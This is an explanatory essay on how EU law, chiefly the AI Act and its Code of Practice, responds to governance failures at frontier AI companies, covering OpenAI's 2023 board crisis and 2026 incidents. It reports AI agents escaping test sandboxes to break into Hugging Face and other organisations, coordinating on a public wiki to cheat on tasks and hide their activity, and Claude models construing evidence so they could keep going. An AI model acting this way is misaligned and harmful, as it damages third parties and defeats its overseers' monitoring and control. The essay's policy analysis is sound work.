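# Regulatory responses to governance failures inside frontier AI companies, and the role of the EU AI Act

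## What counts as an internal governance failure: the cases of 2023 and 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies mostly decide for themselves what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Their internal governance is the people and procedures through which they make those decisions. An internal governance failure is a breakdown in how a company makes decisions, checks them, escalates concerns or stops work. A broken lock, for example, is a technical fault, but it is a governance failure if the night guard who notices it has nobody to tell, or tells someone who ignores the problem.

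Two episodes made such failures a matter for regulators. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within five days. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' computers during testing. The European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI, during the first episode. Its power to enforce the Act against such companies began in August 2026, in the middle of the disclosures.

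### Who decides inside a frontier AI developer

The board of directors formally has the most authority, since it hires and dismisses the chief executive. Executives run the company from day to day, and in practice they set release dates and allocate staff and computing power. Safety staff test models and look for dangers, but usually have no power beyond making recommendations. Investors have the rights set out in their contracts, as well as informal influence, because training frontier models costs so much that the company will soon need more money from them.

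At OpenAI in 2026, several layers can lie between a danger and someone with authority over it. OpenAI described them in an August 2026 technical report on the most serious of that summer's incidents. The lowest layer is the on-call staff, who answer alarms and advise whether a test has to stop. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice. In September 2024, OpenAI gave that committee authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge.

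An organisation chart like this does not show who can halt something. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. It distinguishes technical control, which means the system can be stopped, from institutional control, which depends on whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to stop it. A company can have technical control and still meet none of these conditions for institutional control.

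Internal governance failures come in four kinds:

- The wrong person holds the power. An executive who answers for the release date, say, also decides whether a test is safe to continue.
- The person who holds the power lacks information. A board cannot stop what nobody has reported to it.
- A warning reaches somebody who could act, and that person does not act.
- The right person makes a decision and it does not stick, because others have the means to undo it.

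Real cases mix these kinds of failure, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which kind a case involves. The distinction matters because a legal remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. For example, a duty to report incidents to the board helps a board that lacks information, but does very little for one that has reached a decision and cannot make the company carry it out.

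### November 2023: a dismissal that lasted five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money for large models, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole organization. The directors had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft, by far the largest backer, had no seat on the board. According to Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), a comment published before the outcome was known, OpenAI designed this structure to protect its mission and the safety of its technology as it grew towards a valuation of $88 billion.

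On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", a phrase The Verge later quoted. The directors gave no example, so employees, investors and the press were left guessing what the board meant.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, announced that Altman would come to work there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had reportedly been a key figure in the dismissal three days earlier. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because Altman and the staff could have moved together to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power, leaving the nonprofit with legal control over very little.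 Chatham House described the directors as trapped between Microsoft and a mutiny. Late the next day OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The simplest reading is that the board made a decision it could not enforce. Several people closer to the events have blamed something else. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. On her account, the trouble began with the board's lack of information, and the dismissal was an attempt to fix it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the reconstituted board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than any concern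 about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required removal. The investigation did little to reassure the staff, according to The Verge. Altman's loudest defenders, who wanted faster AI development, scorned the board itself, in effect arguing that the wrong people had held power. Chatham House allowed for more ordinary causes, such as personal rivalry or a share sale at risk.

These accounts disagree about why the board acted and whether it should have, but they largely agree about what happened to its decision. The board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, yet it could not make the dismissal last a week. Its vague explanation made matters worse. Employees had a share sale at stake and heard no reason that might have outweighed it. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of them, but it is less likely to have changed Microsoft's mind.

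The affair immediately drew attention in Brussels, where the AI Act was in its last weeks of negotiation. OpenAI remained under pressure to meet release dates. The Verge reported that an unnamed company representative acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety review of its GPT-4o model into a single week, though a spokesperson insisted that it "didn't cut corners". A few months later, the board committee gained the power to delay launches. This was a sensible fix for releases, but the incident that tested OpenAI's governance in 2026 involved a model the company never meant to release.

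### Who knew what at OpenAI, May to July 2026

That model was a research prototype that a small number of staff used inside OpenAI. OpenAI ran it as an "agent", meaning that it worked through long tasks on its own using software tools. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection. Some tests measured skill at attacking computer systems, so the usual safeguards were off. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report.

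| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal team sees some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
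| 4–6 July | An internal service fails, and investigators find that someone has taken administrator control of it | The leaders of the response, who are unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The same people |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | Nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | Nobody has made the connection |
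| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads investigators from OpenAI's own network to Hugging Face | Security staff, then the executives; OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach | The public |

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* cites the technical report's finding that agents had also been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

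Three moments in this sequence matter for governance. In late May, people inside OpenAI saw the agents, but the information did not reach the leadership. OpenAI identifies these people only as an internal team. According to a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, the engineers did not understand the wider significance of the traffic until an audit in July. This partly explains why the leadership was not informed.

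The alarm of 27 June is a clearer case of an ineffective warning. The responders got the diagnosis largely right. They found the message board and saw that agents were using it to move around the network, but they advised against stopping the run, and it continued. They may have thought the alarm showed the test working as planned, since a test of hacking ability is expected to produce hacking.

Lack of information explains the events of 5 to 8 July better than a stop that failed to hold. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it, but agents were on the open internet again a day after testing resumed. Those in charge had closed the route they had found. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI conceded that these leaders did not know of the message board or see why it mattered. The rebuild wiped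 the board by accident, and the agents soon made another.

The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have", which implies more blame. OpenAI also acknowledged that its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests, although it already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Management chose where to use the monitoring, so this gap was a governance failure at least as much as an engineering one. OpenAI has since promised to settle who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such rules were presumably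 missing or unclear before the incident, which also suggests a governance failure.

The failures described so far involved information that did not reach executives. Reporting by the New York Times on 29 September suggested a more culpable failure, in which executives had been warned. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article, which reports that two employees had written to top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, and the two employees said that no extra security measures followed. A Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that, according to staff, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief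 information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved.

If that is accurate, a warning reached the company's leaders and they put the release schedule first. In that case, it is fair to ask whether the people responsible for the schedule should have been the ones to weigh the warning. The evidence is decent but not conclusive. The Times saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed comes from employees who spoke anonymously. Their complaint was about monitoring in general and does not show that any executive knew what the internal team had seen in May.

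Outsiders have not been able to settle the point. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. They studied the models' behaviour. According to Redwood, they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of its investigation were out of scope. The chronology of which humans knew what rests on OpenAI's word. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, interviewed in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), saw a structural problem because groups like METR get access only at the company's discretion and want to be let in again.

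### The German wiki

The next disclosure came from outside OpenAI. In late August 2026, a group of independent researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters reported the finding on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). From May onwards, the agents had used the site as a message board, swapping advice on how to cheat at their tasks and hide what they were doing. About half the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI. These agents were not on a hacking exercise. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, understood their task to be some kind of web research test with supposedly controlled web access.

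Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that investigators who wanted a wider inquiry had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim that its lawyers had discouraged investigation false, and said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. Nolan noted that OpenAI's later public statement did not say when the company learned of the wiki. Server records show that the agents' activity began in May and stopped abruptly roughly two months later, after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the problem and shut it down, which would put the discovery around July, weeks before the public heard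 of the wiki. OpenAI has neither confirmed that date nor offered another.

In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI argued that the industry has no agreed standard for reporting misbehaviour of this kind and that it was "past time" to define one. The point is fair about publication, but it does not explain why an inquiry inside the company should have stayed narrow, if the four sources are right that it did. By October the dispute had shifted to personnel. OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and three former employees answered the allegations about their firings in an open letter, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

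### What Anthropic found in its own records

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched its old test records for similar incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It informed the organisations concerned on 27 July and published on 30 July. In each incident, a Claude model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online and got into a real organisation's systems. The worst of the three exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

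Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither checked. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have received a warning about these events and failed to act on it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the company was unaware of the problem for about three months. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that a big security drive in the spring had overlooked tests, "third-party evaluations above all". For that drive, it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It had separately frozen changes to its training environments for roughly a month, so it could evidently stop work when it saw a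 reason to, but it was not looking for problems in these tests.

The same document does describe a small case in which warnings had no effect. Automated monitors had flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such lapses contributed to the models' conduct in the incidents but has not established this.

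In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its July search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September it judged that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Anthropic acknowledged that speed had contributed to the errors in its first account, which it published within a week of starting to look.

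Anthropic acted more promptly than OpenAI, and nobody there is known to have overruled an internal alarm, but Anthropic wrote nearly all of the record on which this comparison rests. METR's inquiry at Anthropic has better terms than the one at OpenAI. It lasts an initial eight weeks, includes records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

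### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is product law. Like the EU's rules on toys or medical devices, it governs what companies supply on the European market, and most of its duties depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available in the EU. Anyone who develops a model and places it on that market under their own name is its "provider", wherever they are based, so OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers. The Act affects internal governance through the duties that a provider has to organise itself to meet, but it does not tell a company how to choose its directors or when it may dismiss its chief executive.

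The part of the Act relevant to these companies covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, have further duties. They must also test these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic. It uses this figure as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the European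 Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, only on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened less than three weeks before enforcement began. News of the German wiki broke a month after enforcement began, and the Commission soon confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. The scope of the rules may prove a bigger problem than their timing. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been on any market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model at all.

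## Self-regulation or binding law: the European dispute of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the EU's negotiators had been deadlocked for a week over how far the AI Act should bind companies like OpenAI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on one text. They negotiated it with the European Commission, which had drafted the law, in closed meetings known as trilogues. The last trilogue of the year was set for 6 December, and the 2024 European elections left little time after that.

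### The two options

The dispute concerned "foundation models", the usual name in 2023 for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for them, but the success of ChatGPT made that hard to defend. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, Parliament's position of June 2023 placed binding duties on the developers of all such models, whatever their level of risk. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, then proposed a tiered version with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. By 7 November it had added enforcement powers. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties, and it could demand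 access to a model.

On 10 November, France and Germany asked for the proposed approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team left the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members of Parliament (MEPs) involved, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10% at best. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50%.

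On Saturday 18 November, the day after Altman's dismissal, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". With one more government on their side, the three could have blocked the law in the Council. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers' own best practices would determine the cards' contents. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that the cards would cover intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European governance body could write guidelines and check the cards.

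The paper ruled out sanctions at first. Governments could introduce them later, but only after systematic breaches of the code and a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong, according to Euractiv (2023), which had seen the text.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is nearly a contradiction, and journalists interpreted it differently. Rinke (2023), in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, wrote of binding voluntary commitments for both large and small providers. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* took this to mean that the rules would bind only companies that signed up. Under either interpretation, a company that ignored the code would have faced no penalty in the early years.

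### The case for self-regulation

The three governments mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same language model can draft a birthday speech or rank job applicants, and only the ranking threatens anyone's livelihood. The Commission had designed the Act on this principle, with strict rules for risky uses and light ones for the rest. Rules for the model itself would impose costs on its developer even if nobody used it dangerously.

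They also wanted to protect European developers. Fortune (2023) named Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany as the companies at stake. Legal compliance costs a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". This was partly industrial policy, but it also involved a governance argument. If Europe has no developers of its own, it will depend on models whose makers take every important decision elsewhere. The joint paper, quoted in Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*, referred to European companies that could "carry our voice and values" in the global race.

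Finally, the three governments wanted rules that could keep up with the technology. They objected to "un-tested norms", and in November 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, nobody had much experience of regulating such models. Parliament and the Council need years to amend a law, whereas developers and officials can revise a code or a technical standard in months. The three suggested starting from principles that the G7 countries had just agreed. Bill Echikson of CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, thought this might let Europe work with the United States instead of acting alone.

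The argument for regulating only uses is the weakest of these. A business that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or fix a flaw in the model, so rules that cover only uses put the burden on the party least able to bear it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made this point in *Protect the EU AI Act*, where it called codes and model cards "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". A stronger counterexample than any available in 2023 came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. No customer had yet used the model, so the danger came from what it could do and how OpenAI handled it.

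Critics also questioned the three governments' motives. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) blamed intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google (2023) did want something similar, and in an October paper it asked negotiators to leave the details of risk assessment to "voluntary codes or similar fora", but that does not show that it persuaded Paris or Berlin. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv and was interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, thought that lobbying by the big American companies tended to unite politicians against them. He gave more weight to Mistral, which had a former French state secretary among its founders and direct access to President Emmanuel Macron.

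### OpenAI's crisis as an argument

Supporters of binding rules took up the OpenAI affair within days. Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quotes Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's negotiations, as saying the affair showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". It also reports that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, saw a lack of transparency and a dependence on a few influential companies, and concluded that regulation was necessary. Her view counted for more than most because her government had a vote in the Council. On 20 November, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote an open letter to European leaders. Marcus (2023) argued that companies could not regulate AI by themselves when "even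 their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted", and begged the leaders not to gut the Act.

The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded differently. He announced that Altman and his team were welcome in France.

The fullest version of the argument came from three lawyers writing for Lawfare, an American site on law and security. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, reasoned roughly as follows:

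1. OpenAI had an unusual structure designed to put its mission ahead of profit, with a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive.
2. When the board used that power, employees and Microsoft forced it to back down within days.
3. Similar commercial pressure acts on any company that values safety and also wants to sell AI.
4. So no AI company can credibly promise to go slowly.
5. If society wants AI companies to slow down, governments will have to make them.

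OpenAI's board is a small sample from which to generalize to every other company. A defender can answer that if a board with so much formal power could not hold out, a weaker one is unlikely to. But this board had little besides formal power, and a better-prepared one might have won. Lostri and colleagues' comparison with cybersecurity supports their argument better, because it covers a whole industry over decades. The US government relied on voluntary cybersecurity frameworks for years and eventually called for software makers to be held accountable.

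They also assumed that the board had dismissed Altman because he was not cautious enough, while admitting that the details were "sketchy". WilmerHale's review later found that product safety concerns were not the reason. If so, the affair is poor evidence that commercial pressure overrides safety. The board's inability to enforce its decision is still reason enough to distrust any promise that depends on a board.

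Another difficulty in using the affair against the joint paper is that the two involved different kinds of self-regulation. OpenAI's board relied on corporate structure, while France, Germany and Italy were proposing a common code with an outside body to check compliance. A company with a weak board could still publish accurate model cards. The affair is evidence against the three countries' proposal mainly because of the initial period without sanctions, when a company's compliance would have depended on the goodwill of its managers and on whether anyone inside could overrule them.

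The conclusion also assumes that binding rules would work better. Lostri and colleagues did not claim this, and they took no position on what regulation should look like or whether it was the right strategy overall. None of the duties under discussion in Brussels would have prevented Altman's reinstatement or kept the old board in place. The best argument for binding duties is more modest. A legal duty to test a model and report accidents applies whoever wins a boardroom fight, so the public does not have to rely on the right side winning.

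Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, wanted to change whom the companies answer to. They proposed that large providers should owe fiduciary duties, a strict legal obligation to act in other people's interests. OpenAI is an awkward example for their proposal because its directors already had a duty of this kind but lacked the means to act on it.

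### The compromise of December 2023

Officials kept seeking a compromise during the crisis. The Commission circulated one on 19 November, according to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for AI, was open to changing the rules on foundation models as long as transparency duties remained, according to *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (IAPP, 2023).

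Parliament's negotiators also offered to compromise at a meeting on 27 November. They said they could accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all models, and binding rules on security, evaluation and testing for those with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency answered that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported no progress.

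The next day, however, the presidency sent the governments a draft that went further. In its covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency played this down by promising "only very limited obligations". But the draft articles required providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Providers could show compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice. Those who did not follow the code had to prove compliance in some other adequate way. The draft also excluded research and prototyping before a model's release, an exclusion that became very important in 2026.

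The member states' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. France was still holding out for "regulated self-regulation", Table.Media reported in *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. The trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators agreed on foundation models within its first 22 hours. They reached a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December.

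| | Joint paper, 18 November | Presidency draft, 28 November | Deal, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Model cards, under a code | Evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None reported | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same, plus evaluation, adversarial testing and energy reporting |
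| Training computation that triggers them | None | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Role of the code | Contains the rules | Gives a presumption that the provider complies | Helps providers comply |
| Enforcement | No sanctions at first | AI Office | AI Office, with fines |

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". It had prevailed on the central question, because the most capable models now came under binding duties. Parliament also won a threshold ten times lower than the one in the November draft, which brought more models into the strict tier. But developers of smaller models no longer had to carry out evaluations, which helped companies such as Mistral.

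The three governments got their code, but with a different function. Their paper made the code itself the rule, whereas the Act sets the duty in law and uses the code to supply the detail. For example, the Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests to run, how often, or who inside the company should see the results. A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duty. The code also has less legal weight in the final Act than in the November draft, because following it helps a provider demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of compliance. If no adequate code is ready in time, the Commission can impose its own common rules.

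This arrangement made the law easier to update, as the three governments had wanted, but it postponed part of the argument. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported a 2025 letter in which seven MEPs who had worked on the Act protested that the latest draft of the Code had made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The MEPs had won binding duties in 2023, but the Code's drafters were now deciding how much those duties covered.

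### Did the crisis change the outcome?

Echikson suggested at the time that the OpenAI debacle could derail the French, German and Italian push for self-regulation, since negotiators could now say that even OpenAI's own board shared their fears. Three weeks after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the EU agreed on binding rules.

The timing makes it unlikely that the crisis had a large effect. Parliament had wanted binding duties since June, and the Spanish presidency had proposed them before the crisis began. The idea of leaving the details for later also predated it. On 15 November, two days before the dismissal, Benifei suggested that letting the future EU authority for AI settle some of the rules might ease the deadlock, although he disliked the idea. The main opponents do not seem to have been swayed. France was still resisting two weeks after the dismissal, and Bertuzzi recalled that in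 the week of the final talks, French and German ministers were still saying that the text was not ready and asking the negotiators not to rush.

The talks left no public record, and what negotiators told the press in November was part of the bargaining. Bertuzzi's account, given the day after the deal, is more useful. He attributed the result to Parliament's determination, French and German concern for their start-ups, academic advice on regulating models at the source, and strong political pressure to finish. He did not mention the events at OpenAI. Hendrix never asked him about them, so the omission proves little, but he would probably have mentioned them if they had been decisive.

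The content of the Act also suggests that the affair did not shape the law. The Act has nothing on boards, on who may dismiss a chief executive, or on what investors may do when a board tries. Its duties on general-purpose models address concerns Parliament already had in the summer of 2023, such as opaque training data and untested capabilities.

The crisis probably gave Parliament's negotiators a better argument without changing their demands. It may have helped them in the last ten days of talks, when the threshold fell and adversarial testing was added to the list of duties, but ordinary bargaining against a deadline would explain both changes just as well.

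## Responsibility inside the company: what the AI Act and its Code require

The AI Act places duties on frontier AI developers but leaves them almost entirely free to choose who inside the company carries them out. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, goes much further into internal governance, but signing it is voluntary.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

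Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to produce technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The text as amended in July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the documentation to cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and lets the AI Office or national authorities request it. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

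Article 55 of the EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

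All these duties fall on "the provider", which means the company. Neither article mentions a board, a director or an executive. If OpenAI assigned all its risk assessment to a junior analyst, the AI Office could object to a bad assessment, but Article 55 would give it little basis for objecting to the choice of analyst. The Act comes closest to addressing responsibility inside the company in recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, which mentions accountability and governance processes as an example of how a provider might manage risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

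Under product law, a toy maker, for example, has to sell safe toys. An inspector rarely needs to know who at the factory checked the paint, because the inspector can buy the toy and test it. An inspector who wants to know whether a frontier model is dangerous depends far more on the company, which designed the tests, ran them and decided what to record.

### The legal weight of the Code

The *Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six vice-chairs drafted as independent experts, contains nearly everything the Code says about internal responsibility. It is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

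Following the Code helps a provider to show compliance but creates no presumption of it. Under Article 55, a provider gains a "presumption of conformity" only by meeting harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, mistakenly credited the Code with a presumption of conformity and called this a strong incentive to sign. Without that presumption, the AI Office could accept in a dispute that a company had followed the Code closely and still find that it had left a serious risk in place.

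Signing the Code mostly makes dealing with the regulator easier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep their commitments. Companies that do not sign have to report the measures they take instead, and the Commission expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

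That comparison gives the Code some force even over companies that reject it. A company that has not signed the Code does not need a risk committee on its board, but it may well have to explain what it has instead.

Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have let it hold every provider to the same text. Lawmakers removed this power in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, as amended, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Its fallback power to impose common rules is of little use here because it has already found this code adequate.

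### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, a day before the duties began to apply in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are small companies whose models are unlikely to have systemic risk, so the safety chapter makes little difference to them.

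xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For internal governance its partial signature is as good as a full one, because the relevant commitments are all in the chapter it signed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The well-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories either.

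Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some force on internal governance. Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate risks, but it does not obviously require a board committee. The drafters cited Article 55 and recital 114 as their legal basis, and the best argument for them is the practical one that a company can hardly keep a risk under control if nobody there is responsible for it. This is a good reason to make companies name somebody but a weaker reason to insist on a particular committee or job title, which may be why the Code offers its detailed arrangement as only one way to comply.

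### Commitment 8: four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the Code covers internal responsibility and contains three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The Code follows EU usage in calling a company's top decision-makers its "management body", which has a supervisory function (the board) and an executive function (the chief executive and other senior managers).

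A company counts as meeting Measure 8.1 if it adopts the following arrangement, as far as is appropriate to the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
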